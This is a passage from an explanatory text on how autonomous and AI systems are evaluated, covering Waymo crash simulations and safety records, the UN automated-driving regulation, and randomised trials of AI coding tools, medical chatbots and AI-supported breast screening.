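The result for responders is more informative, because the Waymo car faced an emergency that someone else had created. The perfect score for initiators is less surprising. Waymo designs its cars to obey traffic laws, and an automated driver cannot be drunk or drowsy, so it should not repeat many of the errors that started these crashes. It might make errors of its own, but simulating human crashes is unlikely to reveal them. Every case had already ended in a death, so the software could hardly produce a worse outcome. To find crashes that the software would cause and people would not, engineers also have to simulate the ordinary journeys that people completed safely.

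Each simulation also produced only one outcome. The researchers did not model the uncertainty in their reconstructions, even though a difference of one metre can turn a near miss into a fatal crash, as it can for the shuttle. They caution against treating the results as a full estimate of the safety benefit and suggest comparing the system with an attentive human driver, which would be a harder test than comparing it with the people who crashed.

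### The UN approval scheme

On 24 June 2026, the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a UN body, approved the first global rules for cars that do all the driving themselves under stated conditions. The rules include cars that may ask a person to take over, but not ordinary driver assistance. They require several kinds of evidence, since each one has gaps that another can partly fill:

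| Evidence | What it adds | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Many dangerous situations, quickly and safely | Depends on the models |
| Track tests | Real brakes and sensors in staged emergencies | Few runs in artificial surroundings |
| Road tests | Real traffic and real people | Serious dangers seldom arise |
| Audit | A check on the maker's procedures and safety case | Does not observe the car driving |
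| Monitoring in service | Results from actual use | Problems emerge after the public is exposed |

The forum put the same technical rules into two legal instruments. One is UN Regulation No. 185, which binds the countries that apply it and obliges them to accept each other's approvals. In a notice dated 30 July 2026, the United Nations (2026) gave member countries six months to object. The regulation takes effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them object.

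The other instrument, Global Technical Regulation No. 26, is for a group of countries that includes the United States, China and Canada. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes such regulations as non-binding templates. Each country decides whether and how to write them into its own law. China published a mandatory standard on the day of the UN notice. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules, the standard applies to new vehicle types from 1 July 2027.

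Under the UN rules, a car must drive at least as safely as a competent and careful human. Japan's representative told the forum that the drafts relied more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). This gives makers of very different vehicles some freedom, but somebody still has to decide how safely a competent and careful human drives. Op den Camp and de Gelder describe one attempt to define this standard, in which expert assessors rate people's driving and researchers turn acceptable behaviour into formulas. So far it covers keeping a distance from the car ahead on motorways.

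Beijing Daily's *中国牵头制定 全球首个自动驾驶全球技术法规获批* (2026) reports that China's standard adds uniform test scenarios to the UN methods. Uniform scenarios make cars easier to compare, but they also let makers prepare for the test, as the maker of the hospital robot did for its practice course. Preparing this way is harder under the UN approach, because assessors can choose their own confirmatory tests, including some at the edge of the operational domain or outside it.

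### Scenarios nobody imagined

A simulator can combine known elements in ways its builders did not expect, such as low sun, a wet road and a pedestrian behind an umbrella. But if nobody has modelled a mattress sliding off a lorry, 96 million successful runs are no evidence that the shuttle can avoid one. Regulators check whether makers have covered reasonably foreseeable conditions. DGITM (2023), the French government's transport directorate, counts wrong-way drivers and people who suddenly cross the road among these, though it accepts that a car may not avoid every resulting collision.

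Engineers can roughly estimate how often the shuttle will meet a type of encounter they have not yet recorded. Suppose they record 50,000 encounters on its route and sort them into types, and 25 of the types occur exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate, a standard statistical method, puts the chance that the next encounter is of an unseen type at 25/50,000, or 1 in 2,000. With 200 encounters a day, the shuttle would meet a new type about every ten days. ISO 21448 calls for an argument that new hazards are rare, and engineers can use this estimate to quantify it. However, the estimate does not account for severity, so a man in a chicken costume counts the same as a collapsed bridge. It also holds only for similar streets and seasons, and it changes if the engineers sort the encounters into finer types.

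Some scenarios will therefore enter the catalogue only after a vehicle has encountered them, possibly after someone has been hurt. The UN rules require makers to report collisions, emergency manoeuvres and driving outside the operational domain, and to submit safety data every year (Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith, 2026, *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*). Waymo considers every collision it observes for inclusion in a test collection of several thousand scenarios. Once a scenario is added, engineers can run it on each later version of the software.

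## Trials with users

Waymo could test its software in simulated crashes, without passengers, because its cars do all the driving themselves. Many other systems depend on what people do with them. A medical chatbot helps only if its user describes their symptoms well enough, understands the reply and acts on it, and a simulator can't easily predict whether they will. In a randomised trial, researchers recruit the kind of people who will use a system, randomly choose who gets it, and compare what happens with and without it.

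### What random assignment adds

The hospital's patients waited 40 minutes for medicine when porters brought it and 43 minutes when the robot did. This comparison could mislead if the two figures come from different months. If flu filled the wards during the robot's month, nurses would have taken longer to sort the medicines anyway, and the robot may even have saved time. Comparing wards where staff wanted the robot with wards where staff refused it would have a similar problem, because staff on calm wards may be more willing to try it.

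The hospital could instead toss a coin each morning to decide whether the robot or the porters deliver that day. Over enough days, flu, staff shortages and everything else that affects the wait, including causes nobody has thought of, will be spread about equally between robot days and porter days. Any remaining difference in the wait is due to either the robot or luck, and the hospital can calculate how much luck is likely to contribute.

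The hospital can also calculate beforehand how many deliveries it needs. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of *d* minutes at the usual 5% significance level, the robots and the porters each need to make about 16*s*²/*d*² deliveries, where *s* is the standard deviation of the waits (roughly, how far a typical wait is from the average). If *s* is 20 minutes and the hospital cares about a difference of 3 minutes, it needs about 710 deliveries by robot and 710 by porter. The real number is higher, because deliveries on the same day are not independent.

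A trial like this measures the effect of offering people a system. Unlike benchmark scores, its results include people who ignore the system or use it badly.

### Experienced developers with AI tools

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tested AI coding tools in a randomized trial between February and June 2025. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial, in which 16 developers listed real tasks from open-source projects they already worked on. METR then randomly decided, for each task, whether the developer could use AI. The developers completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 with it prohibited. When allowed AI, they mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, and the models Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Because the developers defined the tasks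 beforehand, AI could not make them look more productive by writing longer code or splitting one task into several.

Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. Almost everyone had expected the opposite:

| Source of the figure | Change in completion time with AI |
|---|---|
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | 24% shorter |
| Developers' estimate after the trial | 20% shorter |
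| Forecast by machine learning experts | 38% shorter |
| Forecast by economists | 39% shorter |
| Measured result | 19% longer |

On average, a task that would take 100 minutes without AI took 119 minutes with it, and developers believed afterwards that it had taken 80. They misjudged AI's effect on their speed even though they could tell long tasks from short ones. Their forecasts for individual tasks had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, both with and without AI.

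Screen recordings offer a partial explanation. With AI, developers spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, but they spent time prompting the AI, waiting for it and checking its output. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes and found support for five, including the developers' familiarity with their projects (five years' work on average) and the projects' size (more than a million lines of code on average). A newcomer to a small project might have saved time. The researchers cite earlier experiments that found speed-ups of 21% and 56%, but on artificial tasks.

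Sixteen people is a small sample, the developers reported their own times, and the interval includes a slowdown of only 2%. Even a 2% slowdown, though, is far from the 20% saving the developers believed they had made. A company that bought the tools because its developers thought they saved time would have lost time.

### Developers who won't work without AI

In August 2025, METR began a second trial with newer tools, ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports results from more than 800 tasks. With AI allowed, the returning developers took 18% less time (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new developers took 4% less (15% less to 9% more), so neither result rules out a small slowdown.

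METR considers these figures unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those who did said they had held back some tasks for fear of having to do them by hand. One developer avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20.

Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI, and AI would save one hour on eight of them and eight hours on the other two. Across all ten tasks, AI would save 24 hours out of 100, or 24%. If the developer does not submit the two tasks on which AI helps most, the trial will find a saving of 10%. Random assignment cannot correct this, because it only balances the tasks that people submit.

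METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put some people off. Some participants worked on something else while an AI agent ran, so they found it hard to report how long each task took. METR thinks its results probably understate the benefit and that developers gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier, but it can't say how much more. An outside re-analysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, estimated a speed-up of 20% under assumptions chosen to favour high values, compared with about 6% in the data as a whole.

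Later evidence also points towards a benefit, but none of it comes from a trial comparing work with and without AI. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, whose median estimate was that AI made them three times as fast. They gave a lower estimate for the gain in the value of their work, at 1.4 to 2 times. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew how wrong the developers' estimates in the first trial had been.

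METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined a whole company. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The 2025 trial is therefore poor evidence about today's tools, though its warning about self-reported gains still applies to the survey.

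### Medical advice from a chatbot

A trial of medical chatbots tested capable models with users who had no special training, unlike the coding trial, where the users were experts and the AI was often unreliable. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 people in the UK one or two of ten invented medical scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache. Participants had to choose what to do, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions they had considered. Three doctors had agreed on the best action for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

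The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group that could use whatever they normally would at home. Most of the control group searched the internet or relied on what they already knew. The researchers collected 600 responses from each group between August and October 2024. They also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

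The models did much better alone than the participants who used them. On average, the models alone named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the best action in 56.3%. Participants who used them named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the best action in fewer than 44.2%. These participants chose actions about as well as the control group but were worse at naming conditions. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition (successes divided by failures) were 1.76 times as high, with a 95% interval from 1.45 to 2.13. At that ratio, if 33 in 100 people with a chatbot name a relevant condition, about 46 in 100 people without one would.

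The conversations show where the information went missing:

| Model | Named a relevant condition when alone | Mentioned one in conversation with a participant | Participant's final answer included one |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | Under 34.5% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | Under 34.5% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | Under 34.5% |

The first drop happened partly because participants left out information. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations closely and found that 16 began with only part of the necessary information. In seven of those, the participant mentioned more symptoms later. The models also made mistakes. Two participants described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but the model's advice to one was to seek emergency care and to the other was to lie down in a dark room.

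The second drop happened because participants did not recognise the right answer when they saw it. The models suggested about 2.2 conditions per conversation, and 34% of these were correct. Of the conditions that participants finally listed, 39% were correct, only slightly better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random.

Tests without real users would not have revealed this. The models sometimes scored above 80% on exam questions about the same conditions for which their users scored below 20% in the trial. The researchers also replaced the participants with a language model that played the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than real people, and did poorly on different scenarios than people did.

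The participants were not ill or frightened, and each received £2.25, so some may have made less effort than they would for a real headache. The same applies to the control group, so this doesn't explain why people with a chatbot did worse at naming conditions. A bigger limitation is that all three models date from 2024 or earlier. Bean and colleagues expect newer ones to score higher on medical benchmarks but consider it unclear whether users would benefit. A newer model might do better if it prompted users for missing symptoms, as a doctor would, but a company that wants to offer one to patients would have to test it with people to find out.

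### Breast screening with fewer readings

Screening programmes look for breast cancer in women without symptoms, and they miss some cancers even when two radiologists read each scan. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* cites detection rates of about 70% to 72% in the German programme. Reading every scan twice also takes a lot of radiologists' time.

In the Swedish MASAI trial, software determined how many radiologists read each scan. *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact* (Hall, 2026) identifies the software as Transpara 1.7.0. It gave every scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read each scan scored 1 to 9, and two read each scan scored 10. The software also supported these radiologists in finding cancers. In the control group, two radiologists read each scan without AI.

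*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, reports that the trial found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without, and that radiologists had 44% less reading to do with AI. Screening exists to find dangerous cancers before they do harm, and a higher detection rate does not prove that it does this better. Some small cancers grow so slowly that they would never make the woman ill. Finding one of these raises the detection rate but leads only to treatment she did not need.

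Interval cancers are a better measure. These are cancers that screening did not find and that doctors diagnosed before the next round or, after a woman's last scheduled screening, within two years. Each one is a cancer that came to light anyway, so the software cannot improve this figure by finding harmless ones. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, reported the final results for 105,934 women, whom the researchers had assigned at random between April 2021 and December 2022:

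| Outcome | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The interval cancer rate was 12% lower with AI than with two readers (ratio 0.88, 95% interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers set out to show that AI was not much worse than two readers, and defined "much worse" in advance as a rate at least 20% higher. The upper limit of 1.18 is just below 1.20, so the system passed. The 95% interval also includes 1, so the trial did not show that AI reduces interval cancers. For a hospital short of radiologists, similar protection with 44% less reading is still a good result.

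AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women. If all of these would otherwise have become interval cancers, the interval cancer rate would have fallen by the same amount, but it fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000, or about 0.6 at the favourable end of the confidence interval. Most of the extra cancers would therefore have been found later without AI, if at all. The expert panel takes it as a sign of real benefit that most of them were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. That is plausible, since an invasive cancer can be dangerous in the long run, but only longer follow-up could confirm it.

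The higher sensitivity also does not show whether the extra cancers were harmful, because sensitivity is the number of detected cancers divided by detected plus interval cancers. If all 1.4 extra cancers had been harmless and the interval rate had not changed, sensitivity would still have risen from about 74% to 78%.

The makers of Transpara have since released newer versions. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares version 1.7 with version 2.1 on past scans. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1%. It gave the top score to 44.5% of interval cancers, compared with 45.0% for the older version. A hospital that installs version 2.1 can expect two radiologists to read more of the scans with visible cancers, but it has no reason yet to expect fewer interval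 cancers than in the trial.

### Cost, time and narrow settings

Trials are slow and expensive compared with benchmark tests. In the first METR trial, 16 people together did about 490 hours of work, which comes to roughly $74,000 at $150 an hour. METR expects trials to become more expensive as AI improves, because the tasks people do with AI would take longer and longer to do by hand.

Trials that measure rare outcomes need many more people. MASAI had more than 100,000 participants but only about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without, and the width of the confidence interval depends on those small numbers. With half as many women and the same rates, the upper limit would have been about 1.34 instead of 1.18, and the system would have missed its target. The final results appeared in January 2026, almost five years after the first women joined.

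The settings are also narrow. MASAI took place in one country's screening programme, where two radiologists normally read each scan. Many programmes use only one radiologist per scan, so they have no second reading to eliminate. Bean and colleagues used invented scenarios to avoid putting patients at risk, and recommend that researchers move to more realistic conditions only once a model does well in invented scenarios.

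One way to reduce these problems is staggered introduction, in which everyone eventually gets the system but the order is random. The hospital could introduce its robot on two more randomly chosen wards each month. Suppose waits fall from 40 to 35 minutes on the first two wards, and from 40 to 38 minutes on the wards that don't have the robot yet. The hospital would credit the robot with 3 of the 5 minutes, because waits fell by 2 minutes even without it. Staggered introduction also makes it easier to persuade staff to take part, because no ward has to go without the robot for long.

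Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, used the same kind of comparison for 718 firms that had adopted AI coding tools at different times. The tools raised coding productivity, but the gains did not fully carry over into finished software. With AI agents, colleagues took longer to review the code and sent more of it back for changes. The comparison is weaker than a randomised one because the firms chose when to adopt, and a firm might adopt AI just as it hires better engineers.

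Researchers can also adapt a trial as results come in, deciding in advance when they will look at the data and what would lead them to stop, drop a version that does badly or add a new one. They have to allow for these repeated looks. If a system has no effect, five evenly spaced looks at the usual 5% significance threshold give about a 14% chance that at least one will seem to show an effect. A threshold of about 1.6% at each look lowers that chance to 5%. When researchers add a new version, they should compare it only with control participants who joined during the same period, since conditions may have changed.

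If the main outcome takes years, researchers can agree to report interim measures sooner. ScreenTrustMRI, a trial of software that selects women for an extra scan, has advanced breast cancer within 27 months as its main outcome. Its protocol specified that the cancers found by the extra scans would be reported first, and *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening* reports them. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, MASAI's interim safety analysis covered the first 80,033 women and found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without. This was early evidence that AI was not causing radiologists to miss more cancers. The detection rate could not replace the interval cancer results, because it rose much more than the interval cancer rate fell.

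None of these methods helps much when people refuse to give up a tool they already have. METR has considered running shorter trials with higher pay, and assigning each developer, rather than each task, to work with or without AI. Assigning by developer would stop people from holding back particular tasks, but it might drive away even more of the developers who rely on AI. METR has also studied 5,305 records of its staff's sessions with the coding agent Claude Code to estimate an upper limit on the time saved.

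Another solution is to give everyone AI and vary the version. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot published in November, participants had eight hours to make the same program run faster. METR randomly assigned each of them Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Nobody had to work without AI, and participants couldn't hold back tasks because METR chose the task. This design suits a company deciding whether to upgrade, but it can't show how either model compares with no AI.

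## Records of systems in service

Records of a system in service can cover far more use than a randomised trial, because a trial ends after months or years while the records accumulate for as long as people use the system. They also come from real customers. But nobody assigns the system at random, so evaluators have to find a fair comparison afterwards.

Driverless taxis have the best public records of any autonomous system. Companies in the United States must report crashes to the federal government, and Waymo also publishes how far its cars drive in each city. Together, these records come close to the fleet-wide measurement that IEEE recommends.

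### How many miles without a death

A fleet that drives *n* miles without a fatal crash may have been lucky. If fatal crashes occur independently at a rate of *r* per mile, the chance of seeing none in *n* miles is e^(−*rn*). The 95% upper limit on *r* is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%. Solving e^(−*rn*) = 0.05 gives *rn* = ln 20, or about 3, so the upper limit is about 3/*n*. The same rule gives the limit of 1 in 1,000 for the hospital's lift sensor, which missed nobody in 3,000 trials.

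Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to safety*, asked how far automated cars would have to drive to demonstrate their reliability. The US road death rate was 1.09 per 100 million miles. Setting 3/*n* equal to that rate, where *n* is the number of miles driven without a death, gives 275 million miles. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports the same figure from their work at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation. A hundred cars averaging 25 miles an hour, day and night, would need more than 12 years to drive that far.

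By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, almost RAND's distance. But RAND's figure assumes no deaths, and *Has a Waymo Car Ever Caused a Fatal Accident?* (Reyes, 2026) lists two fatal crashes involving Waymo cars by that date. One was a multi-vehicle collision in San Francisco in January 2025, which NBC Bay Area called the first fatal crash involving a driverless car. In the other, in Tempe, Arizona, in September 2025, a motorcyclist ran into the back of an empty Waymo, and another car then hit and killed the rider, according to Boing Boing (2025). *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (CBS News, 2026) describes a third death, in Dallas in August 2026.

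Reyes, a Texas injury lawyer, stresses that the records do not establish that a Waymo caused any of these deaths. The crashes still have to count, because the human death rate also includes people who died through someone else's fault. Each one increases the distance a fleet must drive to show, at 95% confidence, that its rate is below 1.09 per 100 million miles:

| Fatal crashes so far | Miles needed |
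|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million |
| 1 | 435 million |
| 2 | 578 million |
| 3 | 711 million |

With two fatal crashes, Waymo had driven less than half the necessary distance.

RAND's national rate is also a poor match for Waymo because it counts deaths on all roads, whereas Waymo's figure of two counts vehicles in fatal crashes, mostly in cities. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), provides a better comparison. In four urban areas where Waymo operates, 4,895 human drivers were in fatal crashes over about 222 billion miles on roads other than freeways, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would have been in about six fatal crashes over Waymo's 271.3 million miles. If Waymo's cars were exactly as dangerous as human drivers, the chance of two or fewer would be about 6%. That 6% is encouraging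 but just misses the usual 5% threshold, and a third fatal crash would have raised it to 15%. Waymo publishes no separate result for deaths because it has not driven far enough.

Measuring the death rate takes much longer than showing that it is below a limit. A 20% margin of error requires about 96 events, as it did for the simulated shuttle. At 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, that takes about 8.8 billion miles, close to the 10 billion that Scanlon and colleagues cite. Evaluators therefore look mainly at less severe crashes, which happen more often.

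### What companies have to report

Since 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required companies to report crashes of automated vehicles under its Standing General Order. According to NHTSA, a company must report a crash if the driving system was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before it and the crash had consequences such as a death, an airbag deployment, a tow-away, a collision with a pedestrian or cyclist, or some kinds of property damage.

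Until June 2025, NHTSA required companies to report crashes that caused any property damage. The current rule sets a threshold of $1,000 for many crashes without injuries. Waymo (2025) points out that companies must still report crashes below the threshold if only one vehicle is involved or if the automated car hit something. No records of human drivers follow the same rule, so Waymo stopped comparing its rate of property-damage crashes with theirs. Companies must now report the most severe crashes within five days and the others monthly. NHTSA does not require them to report how many miles they drive.

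People report much less. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) estimates that people don't report around half of their crashes to the police, or a third of those with injuries. Comparing reported crash rates can therefore be very misleading. From July 2021 to December 2024, driverless Waymos had 372 reported crashes on public roads in about 50 million miles, or 7.4 per million miles. Police recorded 4.1 per million miles for human drivers in the same areas, which would make Waymo's crash rate 83% higher.

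Many of the 372 crashes were scrapes that a person would never have reported. Leaving out crashes with pedestrians, cyclists or motorcyclists, 41% of the reported crashes in Waymo's more recent data changed every vehicle's speed by less than 1 mile an hour.

### Waymo's own comparison

Waymo's researchers deal with this by concentrating on more serious crashes and adding an estimate of the injury crashes that people don't report. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, used these basic steps:

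1. They took Waymo's crashes from the federal reports, whoever was at fault, and divided them by the company's driverless mileage.
2. They calculated a comparison rate for human drivers from state crash and mileage records, using the same types of vehicle and road in the same places.
3. They compared the two rates for each level of severity and for 11 types of crash.

Over 56.7 million miles, Waymo's cars had significantly fewer injury crashes, serious-injury crashes and crashes with airbag deployments than the human benchmark. The largest reduction was in crashes between vehicles at intersections, where injury crashes were 96% less frequent (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%). No type of crash was significantly more frequent.

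Waymo has since published results for 271.3 million miles. It gives percentage reductions and the number of crashes avoided, from which readers can calculate approximate crash counts. For example, it reports 841 fewer injury crashes, a reduction of 82.12%. Human drivers would therefore have had 841/0.8212, or about 1,024, and Waymo had about 183.

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Waymo crashes | Crashes expected from human drivers |
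|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 183 | 1,024 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 80 | 437 |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 3 | 58 |

The uncertainty comes almost entirely from Waymo's crash counts, because human drivers cover billions of miles. Waymo's count of 183 injury crashes has a 95% interval of about 157 to 212, which gives a reduction of between 79% and 85%. Its count of 3 serious crashes has an interval of 0.6 to 8.8, which gives a reduction of between 85% and 99%.

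The count of 3 also depends on police records. Waymo includes a crash only if the police report lists a death or an incapacitating injury, and marks the case "unknown" if it cannot get the report in time. Companies' reports to NHTSA use different labels. Teoh and colleagues found two crashes of driverless Waymos labelled serious up to the end of 2024, and Reyes counts four Waymo reports with that label between June 2025 and July 2026. These six and the two fatal crashes make eight. Some may not meet the police definition, but counting all eight would still give a reduction of 86%.

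#### Crashes that people don't report

Waymo assumes that 32% of human drivers' injury crashes are not reported to the police, a national estimate from NHTSA. Without that adjustment, the human crash rate would fall from 3.77 to about 2.56 per million miles, and Waymo's reduction would be 74% instead of 82%. The share of unreported crashes may differ from city to city, and Waymo's intervals don't include this uncertainty. Waymo makes no such adjustment for serious injuries or airbag deployments, so those results may understate its advantage.

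#### Where the cars drive

Streets in the same city can differ greatly in risk. Suppose human drivers have 6 injury crashes per million miles downtown and 2 in the suburbs, and do 20% of their driving downtown. Their average is 2.8. If robotaxis do 70% of their driving downtown, they should be compared with a human rate of 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 2, or 4.8. Waymo adjusts the human rates this way. Crash rates are also generally higher late at night, but Waymo cannot adjust for the time of day because the mileage records are annual averages.

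#### Vehicles or crashes

Evaluators also have to count crashed vehicles rather than crashes. If two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100. A robotaxi company's record is like that of one of those drivers. In 2022 the United States had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles, so comparing a fleet with the lower figure would make it look more than 70% worse than it is.

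### The Insurance Institute's study

Waymo adds unreported crashes to the human total, whereas Teoh and colleagues removed minor crashes from Waymo's. They merged duplicates among 1,692 federal crash records from several companies, which left 977 incidents. They then removed incidents that happened off public roads, incidents in which a person was driving, and incidents that were not really crashes, such as a parking gate's arm coming down on a car. They also dropped two with incomplete descriptions, which left 736.

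Three researchers read the crash descriptions and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police if the car had carried no expensive sensors and no company name. At least two had to agree, and all three discussed any cases still in dispute. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159 crashes, of which 64 involved driverless Waymos. The driverless Waymos had 1.28 such crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, a reduction of 68% (95% interval 60% to 75%).

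These judgements are subjective. The researchers were confident about only 25 of the 64 Waymo crashes and classed the other 39 as "maybe". Without the 39, the reduction would have been 88%, so including them was the cautious choice. As a check, they searched the federal record for mentions of police involvement and found them for 68% of all the crashes classed as "yes", 42% of the "maybes" and 16% of the rest.

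The results varied widely between cities:

| City | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo crashes | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% fewer |
| San Francisco | 16.0 | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% fewer |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% fewer |
| Austin | 0.6 | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 4% more |

The paper gives 3% for Austin and the institute's news release gives 4%, apparently because of rounding. The difference is unimportant because there were only two crashes, so the 95% interval runs from 87% fewer crashes than human drivers to nearly four times as many. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles in Austin and reports 84% fewer injury crashes there.

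### Why the percentages differ

Waymo's 82% covers crashes with injuries, while the institute's 68% also includes crashes that only damaged property. For crashes with injuries, Teoh and colleagues found 81% fewer, almost the same as Waymo's figure.

The two results agree less closely than they appear to, because the underlying rates differ widely. Teoh and colleagues report 0.28 injury crashes per million miles for Waymo and 1.49 for human drivers, while Waymo reports 0.67 and 3.77. Waymo counts any reported injury and adds unreported crashes to the human rate, so both of its rates are about two and a half times as high, and the ratio between them hardly changes.

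In San Francisco, Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, while Teoh and colleagues find 76% fewer. Waymo's comparison rate for human drivers is 6.71 per million miles, and Teoh and colleagues' is 1.27. Unreported crashes account for a factor of about 1.5 in this roughly fivefold difference. Much of the rest is probably because Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo gave more weight to the busy streets where its cars drive most.

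The institute's overall figure for San Francisco is even lower, at 35%. One likely reason is that, as Waymo notes, California police under-record crashes that only damage property, which makes human drivers appear safer than they are.

Even the least favourable comparison, between Waymo's own figure of 0.67 for San Francisco and the institute's 1.27 for human drivers, would give Waymo 47% fewer injury crashes. Waymo's advantage on city streets therefore looks solid, but the size of that advantage depends heavily on which figures are compared.

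### Objections to the safety record

Some critics remain unconvinced that robotaxis are safer. Zipper (2026), in *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, also argues that there are better ways to make roads safer, even if robotaxis prove less dangerous.

#### Company data

Waymo supplies the mileage, writes the crash descriptions and employs researchers who publish the results. The institute's study is only partly independent, because it uses Waymo's mileage and descriptions, and two of its three authors had worked with Waymo researchers on a checklist for such studies. Companies can also withhold information. Cruise, a rival that stopped driverless operations in 2023, accepted a consent order from NHTSA after failing to report fully on a crash in which its car dragged a pedestrian.

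Waymo replies that the law requires it to report these crashes and that it publishes the data, so others can repeat its calculations. Outsiders do examine the crashes. For example, the newsletter Understanding AI reviewed 45 of Waymo's most serious crashes and judged that the one most clearly Waymo's fault was a crash in Austin caused by a mechanical failure, when a front wheel came off.

Insurance claims provide another check because they do not depend on police records or anyone's interpretation of a crash description. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of claims over 25.3 million miles, which found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims. Waymo also took part in that study, though other people filed the claims.

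#### The choice of drivers

The average crash rate for human drivers includes crashes by people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Teoh and colleagues say that a car can have a lower crash rate than this and still not be "safe". Waymo answers that comparing its cars with the average shows how they change current conditions on the roads, and that nobody records how many miles sober, attentive people drive. Data do exist for drivers of newer cars, who make fewer claims. Compared with them, Waymo had 86% fewer claims for property damage and 90% fewer for injuries.

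Professional drivers might be a fairer comparison for driverless taxis. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared driverless cars in San Francisco with Uber drivers, but Waymo had reported only about a million driverless miles there. Waymo says public data on taxi and ride-hailing drivers are still too limited for a full comparison.

#### Changing software

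In *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026), MIT researcher Bryan Reimer objects that Waymo's software and vehicles keep changing, so results from older miles may not apply to its current cars. Waymo replies that most of its miles are recent and that splitting them up would make the results less precise.

Its figures allow a rough split into two periods. Waymo had 34 crashes with an airbag deployment in its first 71.1 million miles, and so about 46 in the next 200 million. The rate fell from 0.48 to 0.23 per million miles, while the comparison rate for human drivers barely changed, which suggests the cars have improved. But a total can hide a bad update, since one that doubled the injury rate for two weeks would add only about five crashes to the 183.

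#### Freeways

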